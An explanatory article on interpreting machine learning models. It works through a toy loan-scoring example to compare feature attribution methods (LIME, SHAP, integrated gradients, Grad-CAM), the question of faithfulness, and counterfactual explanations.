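# Data-centric explanations and post-hoc interpretation of machine learning models

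## What it means to explain a trained model

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use such rules to score loan applicants, hospitals to help with diagnosis, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The rules are often accurate, but they are also often so complicated that nobody, including their developers, can say why a particular case came out as it did. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to explain these results.

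Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point out that MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, already had a substantial explanation component. MYCIN ran on rules that people had typed in, so it could display the ones it had used. A model that learned from data has no such rules to display, so researchers have looked for two kinds of substitute. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour that someone produces after training, without changing the model. A data-centric explanation refers to the data from which the model learned. Post-hoc explanations of single outputs get most of the attention. Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, found that most recent surveys of the field concentrate on explaining predictions and only a few deal with the data.

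### A model and its training

A model is a function that turns an input into an output. The input consists of features, such as an applicant's income, a word in a sentence or a pixel in an image. Consider a lender whose model scores applicants with this formula:

score = 0.2 + 0.3·income + 0.1·debt + 0.2·income·postcode

Each feature is either 0 or 1, where 1 means high income, low debt or a favoured postcode. The lender approves scores of 0.58 or more. Ana has a high income, but she also has high debt and lives outside the favoured postcode, so her features are 1, 0 and 0. She scores 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, and the lender refuses her. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight possible applicants:

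| Applicant | Other postcode | Favoured postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 0.2, refused | 0.2, refused |
| Low income, low debt | 0.3, refused | 0.3, refused |
| High income, high debt | 0.5, refused (Ana) | 0.7, approved |
| High income, low debt | 0.6, approved | 0.8, approved |

The four numbers in the formula (0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2) are the model's parameters. A developer chooses the shape of the formula, and training sets the parameters. Training requires training data, here 1,000 past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, and a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's outputs fit those data. One common loss is the average, over all the loans, of the squared gap between the score and the outcome (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not). Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small.

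For most modern models, the training program uses the gradient, which is a list of slopes, one for each parameter. Each slope shows how fast the loss would rise or fall if that parameter grew slightly. The program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again, and repeats this many times.

The same calculus can also explain outputs, because the gradient of the output with respect to the input measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each feature (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*). Even in a model this small, how much a feature matters depends on the applicant. If we pretend that income can vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the slope in income is 0.3 for Ana and 0.5 for an applicant from the favoured postcode, for whom the last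 term of the formula also applies.

Anyone can read four parameters, but a large language model has billions. Hardly any of them represents something with a name, and each takes effect only in combination with many others. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that models learn their own strategies for solving problems during training, that these strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word of output, and that they are inscrutable to the models' developers.

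### Readable models and post-hoc explanation

One response to this difficulty is to use only models that people can understand without a separate explanation. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) described what this might mean. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The loan model meets both conditions. As a real example, Lipton cited FICO, the American credit-scoring company, which gave interpretability as a reason for training its models by logistic regression. This method converts a weighted sum of features into a probability.

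Lipton did not think simple model types are inherently interpretable. A weighted sum with thousands of terms, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Weights can also mislead readers. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other features include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

Post-hoc explanation uses a second procedure to describe a trained model without changing it, so developers can keep the most accurate model they have. The explanation can also be produced long after the model's release. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, counts this as an advantage in court, where an older model may need explaining. The survey also records the long-standing objection that such methods often give false explanations of models that were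 not designed to be explained.

Rudin, a computer scientist, has argued on these grounds for using inherently interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, reply that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable must itself be checked. Their example is attention, the set of weights by which many language models combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output. Researchers can also apply post-hoc methods to a readable model. The loan model is useful for this because its formula provides an independent check on the methods' results.

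A local explanation accounts for one output, such as Ana's refusal, and a global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour as a whole. A global explanation may not apply to every output. For example, "postcode affects the score" is a fair global statement about the loan model, but postcode changes nothing for a low-income applicant. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) uses "global" more broadly, to include documentation of how developers built and trained a system, its weaknesses and the uses they approve. By that definition, a description of the training data written for users is also a global explanation.

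The methods also differ in the access they require. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) divides them into model-agnostic methods, which work with any model, and model-specific ones, which work only with a particular type. Most model-agnostic methods need only to observe how the outputs change when the inputs are altered, so people who can't see the model's parameters can use them. Eight queries would reveal the loan model's output for every possible input. But a model with a hundred yes-or-no features has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, so the best-known model-agnostic methods, LIME and SHAP, use only a sample.

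Methods that use gradients usually need access to the model's internals, but they take little computation. Zhang and colleagues note that altering features one at a time takes at least one run of the model per feature, whereas computing a gradient takes one or a few passes. Tracing an output back to training examples generally requires access to the training data as well.

### Who wants an explanation

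*Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* uses European and French law to identify four groups of people with questions about a model: the person affected, the professional who uses the output, the developers, and the regulator, judge or auditor. In Ana's case, these groups would ask rather different questions.

Ana wants to know why the lender refused her and whether she has grounds to challenge the decision. She has some time to study the answer but may know little about lending and even less about statistics. The loan officer wants to know whether to accept this particular score and has perhaps a few minutes to decide. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) observes that such domain experts want explanations in the terms of their own field and may not need the technical workings. The developer is looking for faults, can read technical output, and is not under much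 time pressure. An auditor is interested in the pattern across thousands of applicants more than in Ana's case, for instance whether people outside the favoured postcode fare worse than similar people inside it.

An explanation that suits one of these people can fail another. Martens and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant with no technical training who receives SHAP output as the reason for the refusal. A developer could use that output, but the applicant may not understand it. Their interests can also conflict. The applicant wants to know the exact income at which the bank would have said yes, but Martens and colleagues point out that this explanation discloses the bank's proprietary threshold.

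They also distinguish why the system denied credit from why the applicant is not creditworthy, two questions that applicants easily confuse. An explanation of the model answers only the first question. Models often rely on proxies, features that correlate with the outcome without causing it, and Ana's postcode may be one. She could therefore learn nothing about her ability to repay from a correct account of why the model scored her at 0.5.

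### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Suppose the lender's model has no employment feature, but the lender writes to Ana that it turned her down for lack of stable employment. She may well believe it, since lenders do care about steady work. Martens and colleagues illustrate an unfaithful explanation with this same reason, cited for a model that never used it.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the way a model arrives at its outputs. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg separated the two because much earlier work had conflated them, which they considered dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast of reoffending along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome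 in that case, worse than having no explanation.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, set out to produce such accounts. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use in advising judges on bail. Race and gender topped the list of facts to leave out, while earlier jail terms and failures to appear in court topped the list to include. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two. To explain it, they fitted three surrogate models, which are readable models that imitate another model's outputs. All three agreed with the original on more than 97% of held-out test cases.

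Forty-one of the students then saw either the model itself or one of the surrogates, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. The underlying model was the same in every case. Of the students who saw its actual rules, 9.1% said yes, as did 10% of those who saw a surrogate that included race, gender and criminal record. Of those who saw a surrogate that used criminal record but left out race and gender, 88% said yes.

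The trick works because other facts in a defendant's file correlate with race, so rules that never mention race can reproduce the outputs of a model that relies on it. Fidelity is the rate at which a surrogate's outputs match the model's. A surrogate can have high fidelity without reaching its outputs in the same way as the model. The groups had only about ten people each, and the surrogates were deceptive by design, so the experiment is good evidence that a false account can win trust but doesn't show how often ordinary methods produce one.

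Usefulness is the degree to which an explanation helps a person do a stated task better, and it is separate from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks the words supposedly behind each of its answers. It marks random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with these markings than without them because they learn that marked punctuation indicates an error, even though the markings have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Conversely, a printout of every parameter in a language model would be entirely faithful but useless to people.

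People can judge an explanation's plausibility by looking at it, and experimenters can measure its usefulness by timing and scoring users at a task. Neither method works for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone who could see whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model, so human approval cannot serve as the test. They also advise against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. An explanation simplifies the model, so it must differ from the model somewhere, and it is more sensible to ask how much it differs and on which inputs. How to measure faithfulness remains an open problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, reports that researchers still rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions can vary from one task or model to the next.

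### Two questions about one refusal

Knowing the formula does not make it obvious which facts about Ana produced her refusal. Low debt would have brought her to 0.6 and a favoured postcode to 0.7. Either would have been enough for approval, but the formula does not determine how to divide responsibility for the refusal between debt and postcode. Feature attribution tries to divide it by giving each feature a score for how much it contributed to the output, so Ana's case needs three scores.

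Training data attribution scores each training example by how much it contributed to the model's decision, so Ana's case requires 1,000 scores. Influence functions, one of the main tools for this, estimate how the model's score for Ana would have changed if a given loan had been missing from the data. The make-up of the data also matters, because 950 of the 1,000 loans come from the favoured postcode and only 50 contain evidence about how everyone else repays. None of this is visible in the formula. Another lender, with 500 loans from each side of the postcode line, could have arrived at the same four parameters and refused Ana with the same score of 0.5, but with ten times as much evidence about people who live where she does.

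## Feature attribution

Ana's case needs three feature scores, but a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels needs 10,000. Software usually displays the photograph's scores as a heatmap. A positive score means the feature raised the output, and a negative score means the feature lowered it.

In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attribution relative to a second input, which they call the baseline. For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, an attribution is a list of numbers in which the i-th number is the contribution of feature i to F(x), relative to x′. They use the baseline to represent the absence of a cause, reasoning that people who blame an event on a cause implicitly compare the event with a situation in which that cause is absent.

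Suppose we compare Ana with an applicant who has a low income, high debt and a postcode outside the favoured area. This applicant's features are all 0 and the score is 0.2. Ana scores 0.3 more, and the two differ only in income, so income gets +0.3 while debt and postcode get 0. Now compare her with an applicant whose features are all 1 and who scores 0.8. Ana scores 0.3 less. Both have high incomes, so income gets 0, and the difference comes from her debt (−0.1) and her postcode (−0.2). Ana's postcode has no effect in the first comparison and the largest effect in the second, although the model and the applicant are the same.

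Both lists add up to the gap between Ana's score and the baseline's score, a property called completeness. Completeness fixes the total but does not always determine how to divide it among the features. Ben is like Ana except that he lives in the favoured postcode. He scores 0.7, which is 0.5 above the all-zero baseline. A high income alone would add 0.3 and a favoured postcode alone would add nothing, so the remaining 0.2 arises only when he has both. Attribution methods differ partly in how they divide such shared effects.

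### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) approximates the model near one input with a simple surrogate and uses the surrogate's weights as the explanation. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME and applied it to text and image classifiers.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise. These are words in a text and superpixels, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels, in an image. LIME then makes many altered copies of the input by removing random selections of parts, deleting words from texts and greying out superpixels in images. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.

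Copies that resemble the original count for more. LIME gives each copy z the weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is a width that the user sets. With a small σ, only very similar copies matter. Finally, LIME chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where f is the model and the sum runs over all the copies. The first term measures how badly the surrogate imitates the model near the input. The second term, Ω(g), is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear surrogates and allow at most K parts to have a weight other than zero. Their program first selects K parts with the lasso, a regression method that drives most weights to zero, and then fits the weights of those K parts by least squares.

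In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that for one post it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A classifier that relies on this accidental correlation would probably fail on posts from elsewhere, despite its high accuracy on the held-out posts.

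The time LIME needs depends on how long the model takes to run and how many altered copies of the input LIME makes. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained an output of a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. An output of Inception, a neural network for images, took about ten minutes. They also note that the presence or absence of superpixels can't explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and that there may be no faithful linear surrogate if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input. But the user can measure how well the surrogate fits the altered copies, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing this estimate alongside the explanation.

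With only eight possible applicants, the loan model needs no sampling. A linear surrogate fitted to all eight with equal weights is

surrogate score = 0.15 + 0.4·income + 0.1·debt + 0.1·postcode

A favoured postcode adds 0.2 for the four high earners and nothing for the four low earners, so the coefficient on postcode is the average, 0.1. The surrogate's score differs from the true score by 0.05 for every applicant, and Ana's is 0.55 instead of 0.5.

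If we multiply an applicant's weight by 1/4 for each feature that differs from Ana's, the postcode coefficient rises to 0.16. With still narrower weights it approaches 0.2, the effect of postcode for someone with Ana's income. (LIME codes "Ana's value kept" as 1, which would make these coefficients negative.) The width σ therefore determines how local the explanation is, and its value does not follow from the model.

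### Shapley values and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. In feature attribution, the features are the participants and the model's output is the proceeds. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in a set S are present. For now, absent features take the values of a baseline applicant. With M features in total, the Shapley value of feature i is

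φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The second bracket is the change in output when feature i joins the set. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that a feature causes when the features arrive in random order.

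The order matters for Ben. If his income is added first, it contributes 0.3 and his postcode then contributes 0.2. If his postcode is added first, it contributes nothing and his income then contributes 0.5. The averages are 0.4 for income and 0.1 for postcode, so the 0.2 that appears only when both features are present is divided equally between them. For Ana, the order makes no difference with either the all-zero or the all-one baseline.

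Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) after noticing that six existing methods, LIME among them, produce explanations of the same form. Each one approximates the model's output by a constant plus one number for every feature that is present:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φ_M z_M

where zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. They then set out three properties that such an explanation should have. Local accuracy requires the constant and the scores to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires a feature that is absent from the original input to get 0. Consistency concerns two models. If a feature's effect in the second model is at least as large as in the first, whichever other features are present, then its score in the second model must not be lower. Lundberg and Lee proved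 that Shapley values are the only scores of this form with all three properties.

Shapley values are unique for a given value function v. This result does not define what it means for a feature to be absent, and different definitions of v lead to different Shapley values.

The result does explain how LIME and SHAP are related. Both can fit a linear surrogate to altered inputs, but LIME's weights and penalty are heuristic choices and generally do not produce Shapley values. The equal-weight surrogate for the loan model is also heuristic, and it fails local accuracy because it gives Ana 0.55. Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that do work. An altered input with k of the M features present gets the weight

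(M − 1) / [ C(M, k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the surrogate to match the model exactly in those two cases. It is also high when just one feature is present or just one is missing. With 15 features, such an input weighs about 1,700 times as much as one with seven features present. LIME, by contrast, favours inputs that keep most of the original.

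An exact calculation needs v for all 2^M possible sets of features, so each additional feature doubles the work. Twenty features require about a million values. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call exact evaluation generally infeasible beyond twenty features. Programs therefore approximate it. Some sample random orderings and average the changes. Kernel SHAP samples sets of features and fits the weighted surrogate, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needed fewer runs of the model to reach similar accuracy. TreeSHAP, a later method for models built from decision trees, uses the structure of the trees to compute Shapley values exactly in practical time.

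### Absent features and correlated data

Most models can't accept an input with a feature missing, so absent features need substitute values. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's average output over inputs that share the known values. Under this conditional approach, if a file records only a high income, the absent features take values typical of high earners. Because these averages are hard to estimate, Lundberg and Lee also offer a simplification that assumes the features are independent and draws the absent ones from the data as a whole. Kernel SHAP uses this marginal, or interventional, approach by default. A further simplification, suitable for linear models, replaces each absent feature with its average.

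The two approaches agree when the features are independent, but features in real data rarely are. Suppose the lender also records whether applicants own a car, though the formula doesn't use car ownership. In the data, half of the applicants have a high income, and exactly those applicants own cars. For simplicity, we hold debt and postcode at Ana's values, so the score is 0.2 + 0.3·income. The average score is 0.35, and Ana, who owns a car, gets 0.5.

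With marginal filling, the calculation draws her income from all applicants, so knowing about the car does not change the expected score. Income gets +0.15 and the car gets 0. With conditional filling, the car implies a high income, so either fact alone raises the expected score from 0.35 to 0.5. Shapley's rule splits this increase equally, so income and the car each get +0.075, even though the model never uses the car.

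Sarpong and Commey recount the dispute that followed. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional values confuse association with causation, and recommended marginal values for nearly all purposes. The car illustrates their point, since changing only the ownership field in Ana's application would not change her score. Aas, Jullum and Løland favored conditional values for risk management. They objected that marginal filling tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a high earner without a car. The model has to extrapolate because its training data contained no such cases, and the resulting scores can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated.

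Conditional filling is also difficult in practice because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another. Aas and colleagues used standard statistical distributions to do this. Frye and colleagues proposed a learned generative model that fills the gaps only with realistic combinations, but this adds another model that needs checking.

The better approach depends on what the reader wants to know. Marginal values suit Ana if she asks which entries on her form the formula used. Conditional values can help an auditor who suspects that the lender's model relies on a proxy. If postcode is correlated with ethnicity, a conditional calculation can give ethnicity a score even when the model doesn't take it as an input. That score could be a useful warning to the auditor, but the lender would be making a false statement about the formula if it gave Ana the score as the reason for her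 refusal. For tables of correlated data such as credit records, Sarpong and Commey advise reporting marginal TreeSHAP values by default and discussing conditional ones when the correlation is structural and meaningful.

### Saliency maps and integrated gradients

LIME and Kernel SHAP alter an input many times, whereas gradient methods use the slopes of the model's output with respect to its features. The simplest gradient method, a saliency map, scores each feature by its slope or the slope's absolute value. One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. For Ana, the slopes are 0.3 for income, 0.1 for debt and 0.2 for postcode. A related method multiplies each slope by the feature's value. Ana's values are 1, 0 and 0, so this gives 0.3, 0 and 0, the same as the Shapley values with an all-zero baseline.

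A slope only describes how the output changes close to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model whose output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so the saliency method gives the feature no credit, even though the output would be 0 if x were 0. This is called saturation. In an image classifier, the most convincing evidence for an object could get little or no credit because slightly more or less of it would not change the output.

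Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT avoid saturation by comparing the input with a baseline and passing the resulting score back through the network, layer by layer. Their rules keep the total score the same from one layer to the next. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the results depend on how a network is built. They argue that two networks with identical outputs for every input should have identical attributions. They constructed two such networks, and each method's attributions differed between them.

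Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, keeps the ordinary gradient but measures it at many points. It moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the slopes along the way. The score for feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope in feature i along the line, and the factor in front is the change in that feature from baseline to input. In the saturated example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the change of 2 gives the feature its full credit of 1.

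Completeness follows from calculus, because adding up all the small changes in output along a line gives the total change between its ends. The scores must therefore sum to F(x) − F(x′). A program can only approximate the integral by a sum over a finite number of steps, and comparing the scores' total with F(x) − F(x′) is a simple way to check the result. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct value, and they advise adding steps when the difference is larger.

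The researchers demonstrated integrated gradients on several kinds of model. In a chemistry network, the method gave identical scores to atoms of the same molecule that had different neighbours. This was suspicious because an atom's surroundings should matter, and it led the researchers to a flaw in the network's architecture. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs, high scores clustered around lesions. The edges of the lesions got positive scores and their interiors got negative ones.

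Integrated gradients and Shapley values are closely related. A Shapley calculation also goes from the baseline to the input, but it changes one feature at a time and averages over every possible order. For Ben, both methods attribute 0.4 to income and 0.1 to postcode, but their results can differ for other models. Suppose a model returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first number, because it is the smaller one at every point along the line. Shapley's rule assigns half to each number, because the output stays at 0 until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

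Integrated gradients was originally justified with axioms, including the claim that it was the only method of its class to treat symmetrical features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. They prove four replacement results, each showing that a different set of axioms singles out integrated gradients among a class of methods. These results strengthen the case for the method, but only for readers who accept one of the sets of axioms, and they don't determine which baseline to use.

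For images, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline. The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is then 0 for any black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is zero, however much the model relies on it. Sarpong and Commey consider this baseline almost always wrong for images and recommend a blurred or average image. Another option is to draw many baselines from the training data and average the resulting attributions, which takes proportionally more computation.

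### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) explains the outputs of convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model. These networks pass many small filters over an image, and each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responded at each position. *Grad-CAM* (2016) uses the gradients flowing into the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of the image regions that matter for a chosen output, such as "dog".

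The program first computes how much the score for "dog", F, changes with each number in each feature map. It averages these slopes over all the positions in a map to get that map's weight. Then it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero to produce the heatmap. In symbols, the weight of map Aₖ is αₖ = (1/Z)·Σ ∂F/∂Aₖ, where the sum runs over the map's Z positions, and the heatmap is max(0, Σ αₖAₖ).

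Suppose one filter responds with 4 in the top left corner and has a weight of 0.5, while another responds with 3 in the bottom right and has a weight of −0.2. The heatmap's top left value is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Its bottom right value would be −0.2 × 3 = −0.6, but negative values become 0. Enlarging this grid to the size of the photograph produces a bright region over the dog.

The heatmap is coarse because the last convolutional layer has far fewer positions than the image has pixels. It also lacks completeness, so its values do not add up to the score for "dog". Because each feature map gets a single average weight, the heatmap can credit the wrong regions when a filter's response raises the score in one part of the image and lowers it in another.

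### How the methods are classed

Sarpong and Commey sort the methods into Shapley methods, path methods such as integrated gradients, gradient and backpropagation methods, and perturbation methods such as LIME. In their classification, Grad-CAM and its variants are gradient methods because they project gradients onto an internal layer. Five choices underlie this classification and can determine an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow from baseline to input, how to generate altered inputs, and what total to conserve when passing scores back through a network. Every method depends on at least one of these choices, but none needs all five. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution is underdetermined unless these choices are stated.

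The table lists the access that each method requires and what it costs to run.

| Method | Access required | Cost of explaining one output |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs only | One run per altered copy, often thousands |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only | 2^M sets of features |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs only | Many runs, depending on the number of sampled sets |
| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | Grows with the number of trees, their leaves and the square of their depth |
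| Saliency map | Gradients | One backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Usually 20 to 300 gradient computations |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and feature maps of a convolutional network | One backward pass |

Gradient methods need little compute, but they do not suit every model. A decision tree's output is constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and cannot be used to tell which features matter.

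### Comparing the answers for Ana

There are now several sets of numbers for Ana. The table adds her Shapley values when the baseline is equally likely to be any of the eight applicants.

| Calculation | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | +0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley values, all-one baseline | 0 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Shapley values, average over eight baselines | +0.175 | −0.05 | −0.075 |
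| Coefficients of the equal-weight surrogate | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The all-zero baseline explains why Ana scored more than an applicant with no favourable features. Her income accounts for the difference, and her postcode is irrelevant because both applicants live outside the favoured area. The all-one baseline explains why she scored less than the best-placed applicant, and here her postcode matters most. The average over eight baselines explains why she scored 0.05 more than the average applicant.

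The surrogate's coefficients measure how much the score changes on average across all applicants when one feature goes from 0 to 1. The coefficient for postcode is 0.1, although changing the postcode changes each applicant's score by either 0.2 or nothing. All of these numbers are correct, and anyone can check them against the formula.

Ana's scores depend on which applicant she is compared with. Because she wants to know why the lender refused her, an approved applicant seems the natural choice, but three kinds of applicant are approved. Compared with an approved applicant who differs from her only in debt, she loses 0.1 for debt and nothing for postcode. Compared with Ben, she loses 0.2 for postcode and nothing for debt. A lender that preferred not to discuss postcodes could choose a baseline that gives postcode a score of 0, and every number in its letter would still be accurate. Ana could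 detect this only if the letter stated the baseline.

Similar care is needed when two methods disagree about a real model. Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, built an interface that shows TreeSHAP, Kernel SHAP and LIME scores side by side for the same random forest, and applied it to a well-known German credit dataset. They treat contradictions between methods as signals for an expert to investigate. Sarpong and Commey would first ask whether the methods shared a baseline and a definition of absence, because otherwise the disagreement may reflect only those choices. Even when every choice is stated, the scores for a complicated model have to be tested by experiment, since there is no short formula to check them against.

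### Attribution to the tokens of a language model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An attribution for a language model usually gives each input token a score for its contribution to one output, such as a label or the next token. Perturbation methods are easy to apply to language models, since LIME already works by deleting words.

Gradient methods need an extra step for text, because a word cannot be moved smoothly towards a baseline. The model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and integrated gradients can work on those numbers. The token's score is the sum of the scores of the numbers in its embedding. Sundararajan and colleagues use a baseline of all-zero embeddings. No text corresponds to this baseline, but they argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero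 represents complete unimportance.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to a network that identifies what type of answer a question calls for. The phrase "how many" received high scores when the network predicted a number, as one would hope. The name "charles" triggered a yes-or-no prediction, presumably by an accident of the training questions. The paper also attributes each output token of an English-to-German translation network to the input tokens. "Morgen" depended mostly on "morning", and "und" on "and". This network was so non-linear that approximating the integral took 100 to 1,000 steps.

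Two further methods are designed for transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of successive layers to estimate how much each input token feeds into the final result. Like other explanations based on attention, it is open to doubt because different attention weights can lead to nearly the same output. The other method adapts layer-wise relevance propagation and passes the output score back through the attention layers and the layers between them.

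Long generated answers are harder to explain. Each new token is a separate output with its own attribution, and it becomes part of the input for the next one. A 200-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt would produce about 220,000 scores. With 100 steps per output token, integrated gradients would need 20,000 gradient computations. One could instead explain the probability of the whole answer, which needs only one list of scores but doesn't show which part of the prompt led to which part of the answer.

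Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, only partly because of the computation it requires. The user must decide whether the features are tokens, sentences or whole documents, and scores for one kind of unit can't be compared with scores for another. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because these models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Finally, separate token scores don't show how words combine. In "not good", each word's effect depends on the other, just as Ben's postcode mattered only because his income was high, but the scores have to divide that joint effect between the two words.

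## Counterfactuals, rules, concepts and the model's own reasons

Ana's attribution scores do not show what would have got her the loan. A score of −0.1 for debt might be enough to account for the refusal or far too little, depending on how close she was to the lender's threshold. Other post-hoc explanations give an altered input, a rule, a curve, a human concept or a reason in words instead of a list of scores.

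### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving one to everyone subject to an automated decision. In their example, a person with an income of £30,000 learns that the lender would have offered them the loan if their income had been £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

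Training holds the data fixed and searches for parameters. Wachter and colleagues hold the parameters fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model, x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a distance. The first term penalises an output that misses the target, and the second penalises a large change to the input. The program solves for x′, raises λ and solves again, until the output is close enough to y′.

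For Ana, let y′ be the threshold of 0.58, let each feature take any value from 0 to 1, and let d be the sum of the changes. A full change of postcode adds 0.2 to her score and a full change of debt adds 0.1, so gaining the missing 0.08 takes a smaller change in postcode than in debt. If p is the new postcode value, the program minimises λ(0.2p − 0.08)² + p, and the solution is p = 0.4 − 12.5/λ. At λ = 50, p is 0.15 and the score is 0.53. As λ grows, p approaches 0.4 and the score approaches 0.58.

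A postcode is either favoured or not, so a value of 0.4 is meaningless. Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam. Race was either 0 or 1 in the data, but the search produced values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They solved this by fixing race at 0, then at 1, and keeping the closer of the two solutions. The same method leaves Ana with two counterfactuals that each change one feature. Low debt would give her a score of 0.6, and a favoured postcode would give her 0.7.

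Which counterfactual is nearer depends on how distance is measured. With plain squared distances, the law school search produced grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Wachter and colleagues recommend instead dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, a measure of how much the feature varies in the data, and adding up the results. This distance favours counterfactuals that change few features. With it, the search left the students' grade averages unchanged but changed their exam scores and, for both Black students, their race, which revealed that the network depended on race.

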